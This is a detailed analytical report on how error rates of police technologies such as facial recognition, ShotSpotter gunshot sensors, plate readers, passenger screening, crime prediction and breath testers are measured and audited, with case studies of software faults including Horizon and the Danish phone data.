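Eight of the ten people falsely flagged in 2024–25 were Black. The Met replied that the sample was very small and that any imbalance was not statistically significant.

Ten is a small sample, but it is not too small to be informative. About 14% of Londoners are Black. Suppose the figure among the people scanned was 40%, because of where the police put the cameras. If false alerts were equally likely for everyone, the chance that eight or more out of ten would fall on Black people is still only 1.2%. The result stops being significant by the usual 5% standard only if about half of the people who walked past were Black. The police don't record the ethnicity of passers-by, so the question stays open, but "not statistically significant" needs more support than the size of the sample. (The calculation treats the ten alerts as independent, and one person who triggered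 several of them would weaken it.)

The makeup of the watchlist can cause a racial imbalance in results even if the algorithm does not, because a watchlist with many Black faces contains more potential lookalikes for Black passers-by. The choice of location adds to the imbalance. Garbett found that 145 of the 231 deployments in 2025 were in wards with a smaller share of White residents than the London average.

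Greater Manchester Police claimed much more than the evidence supported when they answered the same question. They wrote that testing had shown "no bias", and that the person in their one false alert was White British. One false alert can't show whether the system is biased.

The 2026 list gives the location of each false alert but not the person's ethnicity. Two of the 17 false alerts were in Harlesden, where the cameras scanned only about 17,000 faces in three visits. That is one false alert per 8,700 faces, about 30 times the rate for London as a whole. Catford and Harrow also had two each, and Wood Green had two on one day. A local person who looks like somebody on the watchlist would produce this pattern. Chance would also produce it occasionally, given how many places the cameras visited. The police could distinguish between these explanations by checking whether the same person triggered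 both alerts in each place.

### What outside auditors have checked

Statewatch says it is unknown whether the Croydon claim is true, and the same applies to most rows in the table, because only the police judged the alerts. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, carried out the main outside checks in 2025 and 2026.

The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (March 2026) disclosed that Essex Police had paused its live facial recognition cameras before the auditors arrived, after identifying "potential accuracy and bias risks". The post does not describe the risks or give any error rates. It advises all forces to test routinely for bias, including bias from the make-up of the watchlist, which a test of the algorithm alone would miss.

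The ICO's audit of the Met followed in the autumn. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that live recognition received a "reasonable" assurance rating and 11 recommendations, none of them urgent. The force was not refreshing officers' training or officially recording who had completed it, and staff did not consistently understand how to report a data breach. These weaknesses matter because the system relies on officers to reject bad matches. But the audit covered compliance with data protection law, and none of the findings in the article concerns how often alerts were wrong.

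An auditor rechecking the alerts would need the pairs of images that officers saw. The British Transport Police delete alert images within 24 hours, and the Met deletes each watchlist as soon as the deployment ends. Both rules protect the public's privacy, but they mean an outside auditor has to attend the deployment.

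## Audits of gunshot sensors, plate readers, passenger screening and crime prediction

Auditors of other police systems often have more evidence, because dispatch logs and crime reports remain after the alert. But checking which alerts were right still usually depends on what officers did in response and what they recorded.

### Gunshot sensors

ShotSpotter, the best-known gunshot detection system, locates a bang by comparing the times and angles at which the sound reached several microphones. An employee of the supplier, SoundThinking, then listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police, ideally within 60 seconds of the shot. SoundThinking (2026) reported 200,876 alerts for 2025.

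The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covers 50,176 alerts that police answered between January 2020 and May 2021. The auditors relied on the outcome codes officers gave dispatchers to find out what had happened. In 4,556 cases, the code was for a crime that probably involved a gun. The most common code, used 29,480 times, was "other police service", which could apply whether the sound was a firework or a gunman had fired and left before police arrived.

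In this audit, 4,556 ShotSpotter alerts led to evidence of a gun crime, which is 9.1% of all 50,176 alerts and 10.9% of the 41,830 with a recorded outcome. People who cite the audit usually give 9%, but sometimes with the wrong total. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2021), for example, gives 4,556 out of 41,830 as 9%, and the audit's own summary also mixes up the two totals. The dispatch database marks 8,379 ShotSpotter events as duplicates, which the auditors kept in their count. That is close to the 8,346 alerts with no recorded outcome, so many of these may be second alerts for the same noise, in which case 10.9% is the fairer figure. If every missing outcome had been a gun crime, the share of all alerts would still be only 26%.

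SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* replies that the recording is itself evidence of gunfire, and that officers may find nothing because they arrive late, the gunman has picked up his shell casings or the witnesses have gone. It also argues that the audit studied how police used the system and did not test its accuracy. Chicago's deputy inspector general agreed with that last point, saying the report was "not about technological accuracy".

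The company adds that police learned from its alerts of more than 150 homicides that nobody had reported to 911, the US emergency number. The audit lists only 242 murders among the outcomes, so if the company is right, nobody called 911 about most of them. That share seems high, because auditors in New York found that only 27% of the shootings police confirmed after an alert had no 911 call.

### Why an unconfirmed alert may still be right

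The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, published in 2024, separates unfounded gunshot-sensor alerts from those that police could not resolve. In June 2023, New York police responded to 940 alerts. Officers confirmed 122 (13%) as shootings and judged 47 (5%) unfounded, for example because they found firecrackers. They could not confirm or rule out a shooting for the other 771 (82%).

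An unconfirmed alert is one where officers found neither proof of a shot nor another cause for the noise. Real gunfire can go unconfirmed because revolvers don't eject casings, someone who fires from a car may drive off with them, and officers can easily miss a casing on a dark street. The share of alerts that were false that month was therefore between 5% and 87%, assuming officers were right about the cases they settled.

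Some of the alerts counted as confirmed shootings may not have been triggered by gunfire. New York police count an alert as confirmed if they find a gun, casings, video, a victim or an eyewitness, but a 911 call reporting a shooting is also enough, and a caller can mistake a firework for a gun just as a sensor can. There were 89 such calls for the 122 confirmed shootings, and the audit doesn't show how many of those cases also had other evidence.

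The Comptroller, Brad Lander, later ignored this distinction. In the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025), he complained that the system sent officers out to "car backfires and other loud noises" nearly 87% of the time. His own auditors had found a harmless cause for 5%. (He returned the contract because of procedural flaws, and his office said the audit had played no part.)

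The police replied that later investigation might confirm more shootings, but they keep no record of when this happens. They also argued that alerts get help to victims sooner. The auditors found that officers took an average of 5 minutes 28 seconds to reach the scene after a 911 call about shots outdoors, and 98 seconds less after an alert. The police objected that this comparison leaves out the time people take to decide to call. Officers spent about 427 hours that month on alerts they did not confirm, or twice that if two officers went each time.

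### How SoundThinking measures accuracy

New York's contract requires a score of at least 90%, calculated as

score = alerts / (alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed as other noises)

A false alert raises this score, because it adds one to both the numerator and the denominator. In Manhattan in February 2022 there were 105 alerts, 25 missed shootings and five wrongly dismissed ones, which gives a score of 105/135, or 78%. Another 165 alerts for fireworks would have raised the score to 90% without detecting any more shootings.

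A fairer calculation would count only confirmed shootings, among both the alerts and the misses. In 2022, Manhattan had 1,518 alerts and 213 confirmed shootings that the system missed or dismissed. The audit doesn't give a confirmation rate for Manhattan alone, but citywide, 8% to 20% of alerts were confirmed in the months auditors sampled. At those rates, the system would have caught between 36% and 59% of Manhattan's confirmed shootings, while its contract score for the year was 88%. SoundThinking blamed noise and dense buildings in Harlem and moved some sensors, and by early 2023 all five boroughs scored above 90% on the contract formula.

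SoundThinking's best-known accuracy figure has a similar weakness. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), which the company commissioned, found 97.63% accuracy in 2022 and false positives in 0.36% of alerts. It counted an alert as correct unless a police customer reported an error and SoundThinking's own review agreed. But an officer who finds an empty street doesn't know whether the alert was wrong, so he has no error to report.

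Edgeworth tested whether customers who rarely report errors had inflated the result, and found that removing them lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. But the test only compares customers with one another, so it would miss the problem if none of them reports unconfirmed alerts. The 5% that New York's officers judged unfounded is about 14 times the company's figure.

### Comparing sensors with 911 calls

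Officers respond to gunshot sensor alerts and 911 calls about gunfire in much the same way, so the two can be roughly compared. The Pittsburgh City Controller's *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025) found that police judged 25% of alerts and 24% of calls unfounded, and wrote a report after 16% of alerts and 14% of calls. Fewer than 1% of either led to an arrest.

The Controller concluded that alerts were slightly more "productive" than calls, at 63% against 61%. But officers had closed most of the productive cases as "no report needed", a label that does not show whether anyone had fired a gun. The similar rates suggest that a sensor alert is about as good a lead as a phone call. They don't show that either is usually right, because the same noises can trigger both false calls and false alerts.

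Replying to the report, a city spokesperson told TribLive that 93% of alerts in Pittsburgh come with no 911 call, and took this as proof that the system is needed. That follows only if the alerts are correct, since residents may not have called because they recognised the sounds as fireworks. SoundThinking's supporters often cite a 2016 Brookings Institution study, which found that only 12% of gunfire incidents in Washington, DC, led to a call. But the study counted gunfire using ShotSpotter alerts, so it cannot show that the alerts were real. Calls in Pittsburgh also fell by about half between 2017 and 2024, perhaps because residents came to expect the sensors to report gunfire.

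Detroit's figures are the most contradictory. Ramjee and Wong (2026), in *Detroit Is Spending Millions on Gunshot Detection Tech*, counted 5,853 alerts up to November 2022, of which 798 led to the recovery of a firearm and two to an arrest. Police are unlikely to have found guns 798 times and made almost no arrests, so the records probably fail to link most arrests to the alerts that led to them. Michigan Public's *Detroit takes aim at ShotSpotter* (2026) reports that the city's police chief credits the system with 256 arrests in 2025. Ramjee and Wong note that he has also been quoted as giving 78. They asked the police which figure was right and got no answer. Their study was still under peer review in June 2026.

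| Place and period | Alerts | Sign of a shooting or gun crime | Judged false or unfounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, Jan 2020 to May 2021 | 50,176 | 9% (gun-crime code) | – |
| New York, June 2023 | 940 | 13% (confirmed shooting) | 5% |
| Pittsburgh | – | 16% (any report written) | 25% |
| Detroit, to Nov 2022 | 5,853 | 14% (firearm recovered) | – |
| All ShotSpotter customers, 2022 | 270,367 | – | 0.36% |

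The figures in the last column vary about seventyfold for one company's product. Local noise could explain some of the variation, but much of it probably comes from differences in who makes the judgement and what they count as unfounded.

### Alerts as grounds for suspicion

Auditors could trace a stop to 2% of Chicago's gunshot alerts, and those stops involved 1,740 people. Officers patted somebody down after 825 alerts and recovered a gun after 152. These figures are undercounts because police often filed stops under a different number from the alert's.

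To find the missing stops, the auditors searched the written accounts of other stops for mentions of ShotSpotter and read a sample of 72. In ten of them, officers had treated the frequency of alerts in the area, rather than a particular alert, as a reason to stop or search someone. In one, a man crossing the street swore at officers. They saw something heavy in his pocket and searched him for a gun, citing the many alerts and gang activity nearby, but found no weapon. Of the ten stops, the auditors could identify only one that led to an arrest.

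False alerts continue to affect a neighbourhood after officers have left the scene. If fireworks trigger 200 alerts there in a year and nobody marks them as false, the alerts add to the neighbourhood's reputation for gunfire, and residents who had nothing to do with the noise become more likely to be searched.

### Plate readers

Few of the vehicles that plate readers photograph are on a "hot list" of stolen or wanted vehicles. In 2020, the California State Auditor reported that Los Angeles police held about 320 million plate images and that about 400,000 of them, or one in 800, had matched a hot list. The audit was about privacy and did not test how many matches were correct.

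Plate readers raise false alerts mainly because they misread characters or because their lists are out of date. Suppose a police force reads a million plates, 1,000 of which are on its list, and the software misreads 1% of the million. A misread raises a false alert only if it produces a listed number. If one plausible number in 300 is listed, the 10,000 misreads will cause about 33 false alerts. If 5% of the list is also out of date, the stale entries will cause about 50 more.

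The share of alerts that are misreads depends heavily on how many listed cars drive past. With 50 listed cars among the million instead of 1,000, the same 33 misreads would be 40% of alerts. In a randomised trial that police in Vallejo, California, reported in 2018, more than a third of alerts were misreads.

Misread plates and outdated lists of stolen cars have both led to stops at gunpoint. In 2009, San Francisco police stopped Denise Green after a plate reader mistook a 3 on her plate for a 7. She was driving a burgundy Lexus, and the wanted plate belonged to a grey truck. In 2018, sheriff's deputies elsewhere in the Bay Area stopped Brian Hofer, who chaired Oakland's privacy commission, in a rental car. The reader had read the plate correctly, but the car was still listed as stolen after an earlier theft.

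Police forces generally reply that an alert alone does not justify a stop, and that officers must read the plate themselves and check it with a dispatcher. San Francisco had such a rule, but the officer who stopped Green assumed that the crew who received the alert had already looked at the plate. The rule also works better against misreads than against stale entries, because an officer can see a wrong digit but the dispatcher may be checking the same uncorrected list.

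Plate misreads are among the easiest errors in policing to measure. An auditor could take 1,000 stored images at random, read each plate by eye and compare the results with the software's. This would also reveal missed alerts, because the system stores a picture of a listed car even when it misreads the plate. To find stale entries, the auditor would need to ask the police force that listed each car whether the car was still wanted.

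### Passenger screening

Airlines send EU governments their passengers' booking details, known as passenger name records (PNR). National units compare these records with police databases and with rules that describe suspicious travel. When the software flags someone, a staff member reviews the case before passing it on, sometimes under a 24-hour limit.

The error rate of passenger screening became a legal question in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), when the EU's Court of Justice ruled on whether the screening respects fundamental rights. According to EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court*, the judges noted the European Commission's finding that five out of six people flagged by the software were false matches. The Commission's 2020 review gives consistent figures for 2019, when the software flagged 0.59% of passengers and staff passed on 0.11%.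 For every million passengers, the software flagged 5,900 and reviewers cleared 4,800 of them.

In Germany, staff upheld only 277 of about 94,000 automated passenger-screening matches between August 2018 and March 2019, or 0.3%. One traveller may account for several matches. Booking records often lack a date of birth, which makes it hard for software to tell apart two people with the same name.

The Commission took the small share of passengers passed on to police as a sign that the system was well targeted. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, took the five in six matches that were false as proof that automated screening was unsuitable for finding terrorists. Neither conclusion follows from the figures alone. Five false matches for each correct one may be tolerable if a reviewer can clear a namesake in two minutes and the traveller never knows, but may not be if the traveller misses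 a flight. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court treated false matches as a possible reason to find a system disproportionate, without saying how many would be too many.

Staff can quickly check whether the John Smith on the plane is the John Smith on the list, so the error rate for matches against databases is reliable. The error rate for matches against rules is less meaningful, because the reviewer has no known person to compare the traveller with and can only judge whether the pattern still looks suspicious. The sixth person in the Commission's figure, whom the reviewer did not clear, may therefore also have done nothing wrong. To count those cases, auditors would have to follow travellers through later police inquiries.

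### Crime prediction

Geolitica, known until 2021 as PredPol, sold one of the most widely used products for predicting where crimes will happen. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 Geolitica predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crimes later reported to the police there.

Each prediction specified a type of crime, a police shift of just under 12 hours and a box about 500 feet (150 metres) on each side. It counted as correct if somebody reported that type of crime in the box during the shift. Fewer than 100 predictions were correct, a success rate below 0.5%. Route Fifty's *Predictive policing software terrible at predicting crimes* (2023), which republished the article, gives success rates of 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries.

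The journalists left out predicted locations that officers had visited, so that a prediction would not count as wrong because a patrol had prevented the crime. There were few such locations. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) explains that the software made 80 predictions a day, or about 23,760 over the period, so this can have removed only about 130. Police records show 212 patrols averaging 20 minutes each, or roughly 70 hours in ten months. A Plainfield police captain told the journalists that officers had hardly used the software and that he doubted it had helped.

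The predictions may have been better than chance despite their low success rate. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or about 670 boxes of this size. If it had one burglary every two days, a randomly chosen box would have about a 0.04% chance of containing a burglary during a given shift. A success rate of 0.1% would then be nearly three times the rate expected by chance, though officers sent to the predicted boxes would still find no burglary 999 times out of 1,000. To judge the software fairly, auditors would need to compare it with a simple alternative, such as sending officers to the corners with the most crime the previous year.

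Reported crime is also an incomplete record. Burglary victims often call the police because their insurers require it, but many assault victims never call, so some predictions may have been right without anyone knowing. The test worked only because Plainfield's police ignored the software, since patrols to every box could have changed the results. Geolitica closed at the end of 2023, after SoundThinking took over parts of its business.

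### New York's subway weapons scanners

In the summer of 2024, New York police tested weapons scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days. They scanned passengers 2,749 times and found 12 knives and no guns. There were also 118 false alerts, which made up 4.3% of scans and 91% of all alerts. The police did not say how many of the knives were illegal.

Officers could search a bag on the spot, so they knew within minutes whether each alert was right. But they did not search people who raised no alert, so nobody can say whether the scanners missed a gun or there were none to find. The city's subway carries well over three million passengers on a weekday. Scanning them all at the same error rate would produce more than 130,000 false alerts a day.

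### When police decide which alerts to check

The systems differ less in how often they err than in whether anyone can find out.

| System | What shows whether an alert was right | When | What usually goes uncounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons scanner | A bag search | Minutes | Weapons that raise no alert |
| Plate reader | The plate itself, then the current status of the listing | Seconds for a misread, longer for a stale entry | Listed cars with misread plates |
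| Passenger screening | Identity details, or further inquiries for a rule match | Hours for a database match | Wanted travellers whom the software does not flag |
| Gunshot sensor | Casings, victims, witnesses or video | Minutes, or never | Gunfire that nobody notices or reports |
| Crime prediction | A crime report, if no patrol went there | After the shift | Unreported crimes and ones that patrols prevent |

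Police can also change how accurate a system appears by choosing which alerts to answer. According to Denver7's *Denver leaders are deciding the future of gunshot detection technology*, police in Denver respond to a ShotSpotter alert only if it involves three or more shots, comes with a 911 call or is in a known hotspot. The city had more than 25,000 alerts between 2020 and June 2026, which led to 655 arrests. Police did not check alerts that met none of these criteria, so the arrests are weak evidence of how many alerts were false.

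A report that gives only the confirmed share of answered alerts can make sensors look more accurate when police have only become more selective about which alerts they answer. Suppose 100 of 1,000 alerts would yield evidence if officers attended. If police answer all 1,000, they confirm 10%. If they answer only the 400 most promising, which include 90 of those 100, they confirm 22.5% with the same sensors.

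A police force could avoid this by investigating a small random sample of alerts thoroughly, regardless of its rules for the others. For gunshot sensors, officers would return in daylight to look for casings, knock on doors and collect video from nearby cameras. With 200 alerts, auditors could estimate the confirmed share to within about seven percentage points. Some alerts would still be impossible to resolve, but the share would be far smaller than the 82% that New York's officers left open.

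## Software and hardware faults that reached court cases and fines

Most of the errors counted so far come from systems that work as designed. Faults are harder to count because nobody knows to look for them. Some have lasted for years and led to convictions or fines before anyone noticed.

| Fault | How long it lasted | Scale | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish phone location data | At least seven years, until 2019 | About 10,700 cases to review | The police |
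| Massachusetts breath tests | June 2011 to April 2019 | About 27,000 defendants | Defendants who challenged the device together |
| Variable speed cameras in England | 2021 to 2025 | About 2,650 wrong activations | The road operator, after a driver challenged a speeding offence |
| Police National Computer deletions | Days, in January 2021 | 209,550 offence records about 112,697 people | The Home Office |

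Only the two British figures count actual errors. The Danish and Massachusetts figures count cases that a fault might have affected.

### Missing calls and misplaced masts in Denmark

Phone companies record which mast handled each call or message, so police can use the records to estimate where a phone was. Danish police used a program to convert the companies' raw data into a form suitable for investigations and trials, but the program sometimes lost data. For example, it might register only the first four of five calls made within an hour, according to Sophos, a security company. The police discovered the bug and fixed it in March 2019.

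According to EDRi, another error emerged that summer, in which the program had in some cases changed the recorded position of a mast by up to 200 metres. Privacy International's *Flaws in geolocation data collection jeopardise criminal proceedings in Denmark* lists further problems, including text messages with the wrong origin and phones connected to several masts at once, sometimes hundreds of kilometres apart.

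An investigator would probably notice records that place a phone in two cities at the same time. If the program drops one of five calls, the error is much harder to spot because the remaining four look like a complete list. The missing call could have supported a suspect's alibi by placing him across town, or it could equally have been evidence against someone who was guilty.

In The Local's *Danish police data error may have caused wrong convictions* (2019), a police chief superintendent said up to 10,000 cases from 2012 to 2019 needed review. The Saudi Gazette later put the number at 10,700. In August 2019 the director of public prosecutions barred prosecutors for two months from using phone data as evidence at trial or to keep suspects in custody before trial. Police could still use the data in their investigations, which EDRi found inconsistent.

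Denmark released 32 people during the review. Privacy International calls them prisoners, but the Saudi Gazette's word, "detainees", is probably more accurate because the halt applied to pre-trial detention. Their release shows that prosecutors could no longer rely on the phone data to hold them, but it doesn't show that they were innocent. The figure of 10,700 also doesn't show how many verdicts depended on a missing call record or a wrongly located phone mast.

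The data protection authority took until 2021 to act. It criticised the National Police for breaking the rules on police use of personal data and, according to JURIST's *Denmark data protection agency orders police to delete problematic personal data* (2021), ordered them to delete the affected data.

### Breath testers that a state laboratory failed to calibrate

Technicians need to calibrate a breath tester regularly by giving it a sample with a known amount of alcohol and checking the reading. In Massachusetts, this was the job of the state police laboratory's Office of Alcohol Testing. The office often failed to calibrate the Dräger Alcotest 9510 properly and withheld evidence that some results were unreliable, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nearly 30,000 Drunk Driving Cases Marred by Police Misconduct*.

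This came out because the courts combined the cases of many defendants challenging the device. A driver on her own could find out that the office had certified her machine, but she could not see the failed calibrations of other machines. Insurance Journal's *Massachusetts High Court to Weigh Fate of 27,000 Drunk Driving Cases* (2022) reports that prosecutors acknowledged the misconduct in a joint agreement in 2019. Judge Robert Brennan, who was handling the combined cases, excluded tests back to June 2011.

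Excluding the tests did not help people who had already pleaded guilty. One of them was Lindsey Hallinan, who admitted to a second drink-driving offence after learning that her reading was 0.23%. In *Commonwealth v. Hallinan* (2023), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that a lower court should have let her withdraw that admission.

The ruling covers anyone convicted after a test on an Alcotest 9510 that the office had last calibrated and certified before 18 April 2019. Courts must presume that egregious government misconduct affected these cases. But NBC10 Boston noted that the convictions stand until the defendants challenge them. A defendant who pleaded guilty must show that knowing about the misconduct would probably have changed their decision to plead guilty.

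A man later asked the Massachusetts Appeals Court (2025) to grant automatic reversal to everyone in his position. He had crashed his car into a house and admitted drinking, so the evidence against him was overwhelming even without the breath test. The judges replied that they could not overrule the higher court.

Hallinan's reading was nearly three times the legal limit of 0.08%. An ordinary calibration error probably would not have determined guilt or innocence in that case, but it could have for a driver who tested at 0.09%. The courts can't recover either driver's true reading because the breath samples no longer exist.

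### Speed cameras ten seconds behind the signs

On some English motorways, operators change the speed limit to suit the traffic. For several years, some speed cameras switched to the new limit about ten seconds after the signs did. Irwin Mitchell's *Camera Says Yes, Computer Says No!* (2025) gives the example of a driver who speeds up to 50 mph when the sign changes from 40 to 50. A camera still enforcing the 40 mph limit records her as speeding.

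National Highways' *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (2025) reports about 2,650 wrong activations of variable speed cameras since 2021. Highways News' *National Highways admits to thousands of drivers being incorrectly fined for speeding* adds that the fault affected 154 of 400 cameras, and that cameras on the affected roads were activated more than six million times over the same period. About one activation in 2,300 was therefore wrong. The faulty cameras averaged roughly 17 wrong activations each, or about four a year.

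A random check of 1,000 activations would have had only about a 36% chance of including a wrong one. Checking only activations from the ten seconds after a limit went up would have revealed the fault almost at once, but someone would first have had to suspect a delay.

National Highways found the problem after a driver challenged a speeding offence on the M5. It told the Department for Transport on 10 September 2025, and Highways Magazine reports that ministers learned on 13 October that the problem was national. The public learned of it in mid-December, when the transport minister, Simon Lightwood, apologised to Parliament (Lightwood, 2025, in *Roads Infrastructure*). Bennett reported for LBC that a software update was understood to have caused the delay and that thousands of fines could be cancelled.

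The consequences may extend well beyond the 2,650 activations. Winn Solicitors' *Faulty Cameras Could See Thousands of Drivers Reprieved* (2025) also mentions tens of thousands of drivers whom police had offered a speed awareness course instead of a fine. Dropping doubtful cases in bulk may have been simpler than working out when each sign had changed.

### Missing records on the Police National Computer

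The Police National Computer holds records of arrests and convictions across the United Kingdom. A routine program deletes records that police no longer have a right to keep, such as those of some people arrested and released without charge. In January 2021, defective code in this program deleted records that should have been kept.

Early reports put the loss at 150,000 records, and police then warned that it could be about 400,000. The following month, the home secretary, Priti Patel, told Parliament that 209,550 offence records relating to 112,697 people had been lost. The Home Office had noticed the problem within days and stopped the program, and engineers spent the next few months restoring the data.

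This fault led to missed information rather than false accusations. An officer who looked up one of these people would have seen a shorter record, or none. The DNA and fingerprint databases delete entries when the national computer does, so police warned that evidence from a crime scene might not match a suspect whose details they had once held.

The deleted records were easier to repair than the breath tests because other copies existed. But nobody could redo every decision officers had made while the records were missing.

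### Why no single case revealed the fault

All four faults produced results that looked normal. A breath test reading of 0.09% looks the same whether or not the machine is accurate, and a clean police record looks the same whether the person was never arrested or a program deleted the entry. Because these were common-mode faults, repeating a check would usually have given the same wrong result.

Finding the error required information from outside the case file, such as the companies' original records for the phone data and the exact time the sign changed for the speed cameras. Public authorities usually hold this information, and a defendant needs some reason to ask for it.

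National Highways doesn't always release its sign and camera data. It refused a request from a member of the public for data from one place and time on the A1, and the data protection regulator (ICO) upheld the refusal on law enforcement grounds in *National Highways (formerly Highways England Company Limited)* (2025). The decision came on 16 December 2025, the day after the camera fault became public. The published summary doesn't indicate whether the fault affected that stretch of road. A driver facing prosecution has stronger rights to evidence than someone making a freedom of information request, but most drivers accept the fine or the course and are never prosecuted.

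Human review would not necessarily have helped. Police examine the evidence from these cameras before deciding whether to prosecute, according to the government page *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly* (2025). If the record an officer sees gives the old limit, the photograph and measured speed will both support a fine.

### What code review found in New Jersey

Reading a program's source code, the version people write and can read, is another way to find such faults. Defendants in New Jersey won the chance to try this on an earlier Dräger breath tester, the Alcotest 7110, in a dispute that reached the state's Supreme Court as *State v. Chun* (2008). Dräger at first resisted handing over the code, but eventually let two firms examine it, SysTest Labs, which Dräger chose, and Base One Technologies, which the defendants chose.

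Base One reported thousands of possible errors. Most came from an automated tool that also flags poor style, and a long list of this kind says little about whether a breath test is wrong. Some of its findings were more specific:

- The program averaged sensor readings incorrectly. It averaged the first two, then averaged the result with the third, and so on, which gave the final reading as much weight as all the others combined.
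- It ignored some measurement errors unless they occurred 32 times in a row.
- It had switched off a safeguard that would have stopped the processor from running invalid instructions.

Suppose a machine takes four readings of 0.07, 0.07, 0.07 and 0.09. The true average is 0.075, just below the legal limit of 0.08, but this method gives exactly 0.08. (The example exaggerates the problem, because the program averaged raw sensor signals taken in quick succession, which should differ much less than this.)

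The most serious defect was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data than it has reserved space for. The Alcotest normally takes two breath samples and requires a third if the first two differ too much. With a third sample, the overflow could make the final result wrong.

SysTest concluded that the program was reliable, and the court largely agreed. It allowed prosecutors to use Alcotest results but ordered the state to fix the overflow and to recalibrate the machines every six months. It also set out how courts should handle existing results that involved a third sample. It did not accept that the other criticisms made the device unreliable.

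Both sides could claim some support from the review. The defendants were wrong that the code was hopeless, and most convictions were safe. But the reviewers found a defect that ordinary testing could easily miss, because most drivers never give a third sample. The court could then identify the affected cases from the number of samples on the printout, without doubting every breath test in the state.

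Code review also misses some faults. Ten years later, in *State v. Cassidy* (2018), the same court excluded more than 20,000 Alcotest readings because a police sergeant had skipped a required temperature check when calibrating the machines. Reading the program would not have revealed that omission or the failed calibrations in Massachusetts. The English speed camera fault lay in the timing between a camera and a sign, so a reviewer who read only the camera's code might have missed it too.

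### The DNA program in State v. Pickett

Crime scene DNA is often a mixture from several people. Probabilistic genotyping software estimates how much more likely the mixture is if a suspect contributed to it than if he did not. Analysts cannot check the calculation by hand, so defence lawyers have wanted to see how the software does it.

Corey Pickett faced a murder charge in New Jersey, where prosecutors relied on DNA evidence from a program called TrueAllele. Its maker, Cybergenetics, offered to let Pickett's experts read the code under supervision, taking only handwritten notes, with a liability of $1 million if anything leaked. The defence considered this too restrictive for a proper review. In 2021 an appeals court ordered disclosure of the code and related documents, under a protective order to keep them confidential. The trial judge would then decide whether the jury could hear the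 DNA evidence.

Vendors make three main arguments against orders to disclose their source code. The first is that a competitor who obtained the code could copy a program that took years to develop. The second is that the code is very long. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines, and Mark Perlin, the founder of its maker, Cybergenetics, estimated that one person would need eight and a half years to read them. The third is that validation studies are better evidence. In these studies, a laboratory runs the program on DNA mixtures from known people and counts how often it gets the answer right, which vendors say is what a jury wants to know. Cybergenetics could cite more than 30 such studies.

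The argument about secrecy is weak if a protective order works, and courts already use such orders when rival companies sue each other over trade secrets. Reviewers can concentrate on the main calculation, read the company's own list of known bugs and run the program on awkward cases, whereas the estimate of eight and a half years assumes that they read every line in order.

The argument about validation is the strongest. The New Jersey breath test reviewers could list defects, but they needed measurements to know whether any defect changed a result. Still, validation has the same limits as any other software test, and developers carried out or took part in many of the published validation studies.

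Examining a program's code can complement published studies of it. In 2016 a federal judge ordered disclosure of the code for the Forensic Statistical Tool, a DNA program written by New York City's own laboratory. The defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, found a function that dropped some of the DNA data from the calculation under certain conditions. The laboratory had not mentioned this function in its published descriptions. It maintained that the results were still valid, but even if they were, an outsider could not have learned from its published studies that the function existed.

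Reading the code would be less useful for face recognition, because a network's behaviour depends mainly on millions of numbers learned from examples, and a reviewer can't tell from those numbers which strangers the network will confuse. Measured error rates are more useful. A reviewer could still find faults in the ordinary code around the network, such as a routine that attaches the wrong name to a photograph or fails to delete an expired watchlist.

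### The English presumption that computers work

Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. A defendant who disputes a computer record therefore has to give the court some reason to doubt it before the prosecution has to prove that the computer was working correctly.

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require proof that a computer had been operating properly before a court could admit a document it had produced. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, decided that the section served "no useful purpose" and recommended its repeal. The Commission expected that without the section, "the courts will presume that mechanical instruments were in order at the material time", as Mason quotes in *Evidence from computers*. It took "mechanical instruments"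 to include computers. Parliament accepted the recommendation, and the repeal took effect in 2000.

The practical reasons for the change were that prosecutors had to prove ordinary equipment was working even when nobody seriously doubted it, and that cases could fail on a technicality. The Commission also relied on an academic view that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by mistakes in data entry. The Danish phone records are a counterexample. The companies supplied correct data, but the program damaged it, and nobody noticed for at least seven years.

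Mason, a barrister and longtime critic of the presumption, argues that it reverses the burden of proof. A defendant can hardly produce evidence of a fault in a system that the other side controls, and without it she may struggle to persuade a judge to order disclosure. The Law Commission had thought that the burden on defendants would not be too heavy.

### Horizon

The best-known example is Horizon, the accounting system the Post Office introduced in its branches from the late 1990s. Subpostmasters, who run local branches, had to make up any shortfall between the cash they held and the total Horizon showed. Many of these shortfalls did not exist. The Post Office treated them as theft or false accounting and brought many of the prosecutions itself.

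More than 900 subpostmasters were reportedly convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). There had been 90 convictions in the previous 11 years, most of them after Horizon came into use in 1996. The rate rose from about eight convictions a year to more than 50. In each case, a shortfall on the screen looked like evidence that the subpostmaster was dishonest. The national increase should have raised the question of whether so many had become dishonest at once, though the Post Office could also take it as a sign that the new system was catching thieves.

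Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went to prison in 2010 while pregnant. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for more Horizon data but not received it. The scale of the problem became clear only when more than 500 subpostmasters sued together and obtained internal records of known errors. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. In May 2024 Parliament passed an Act quashing the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

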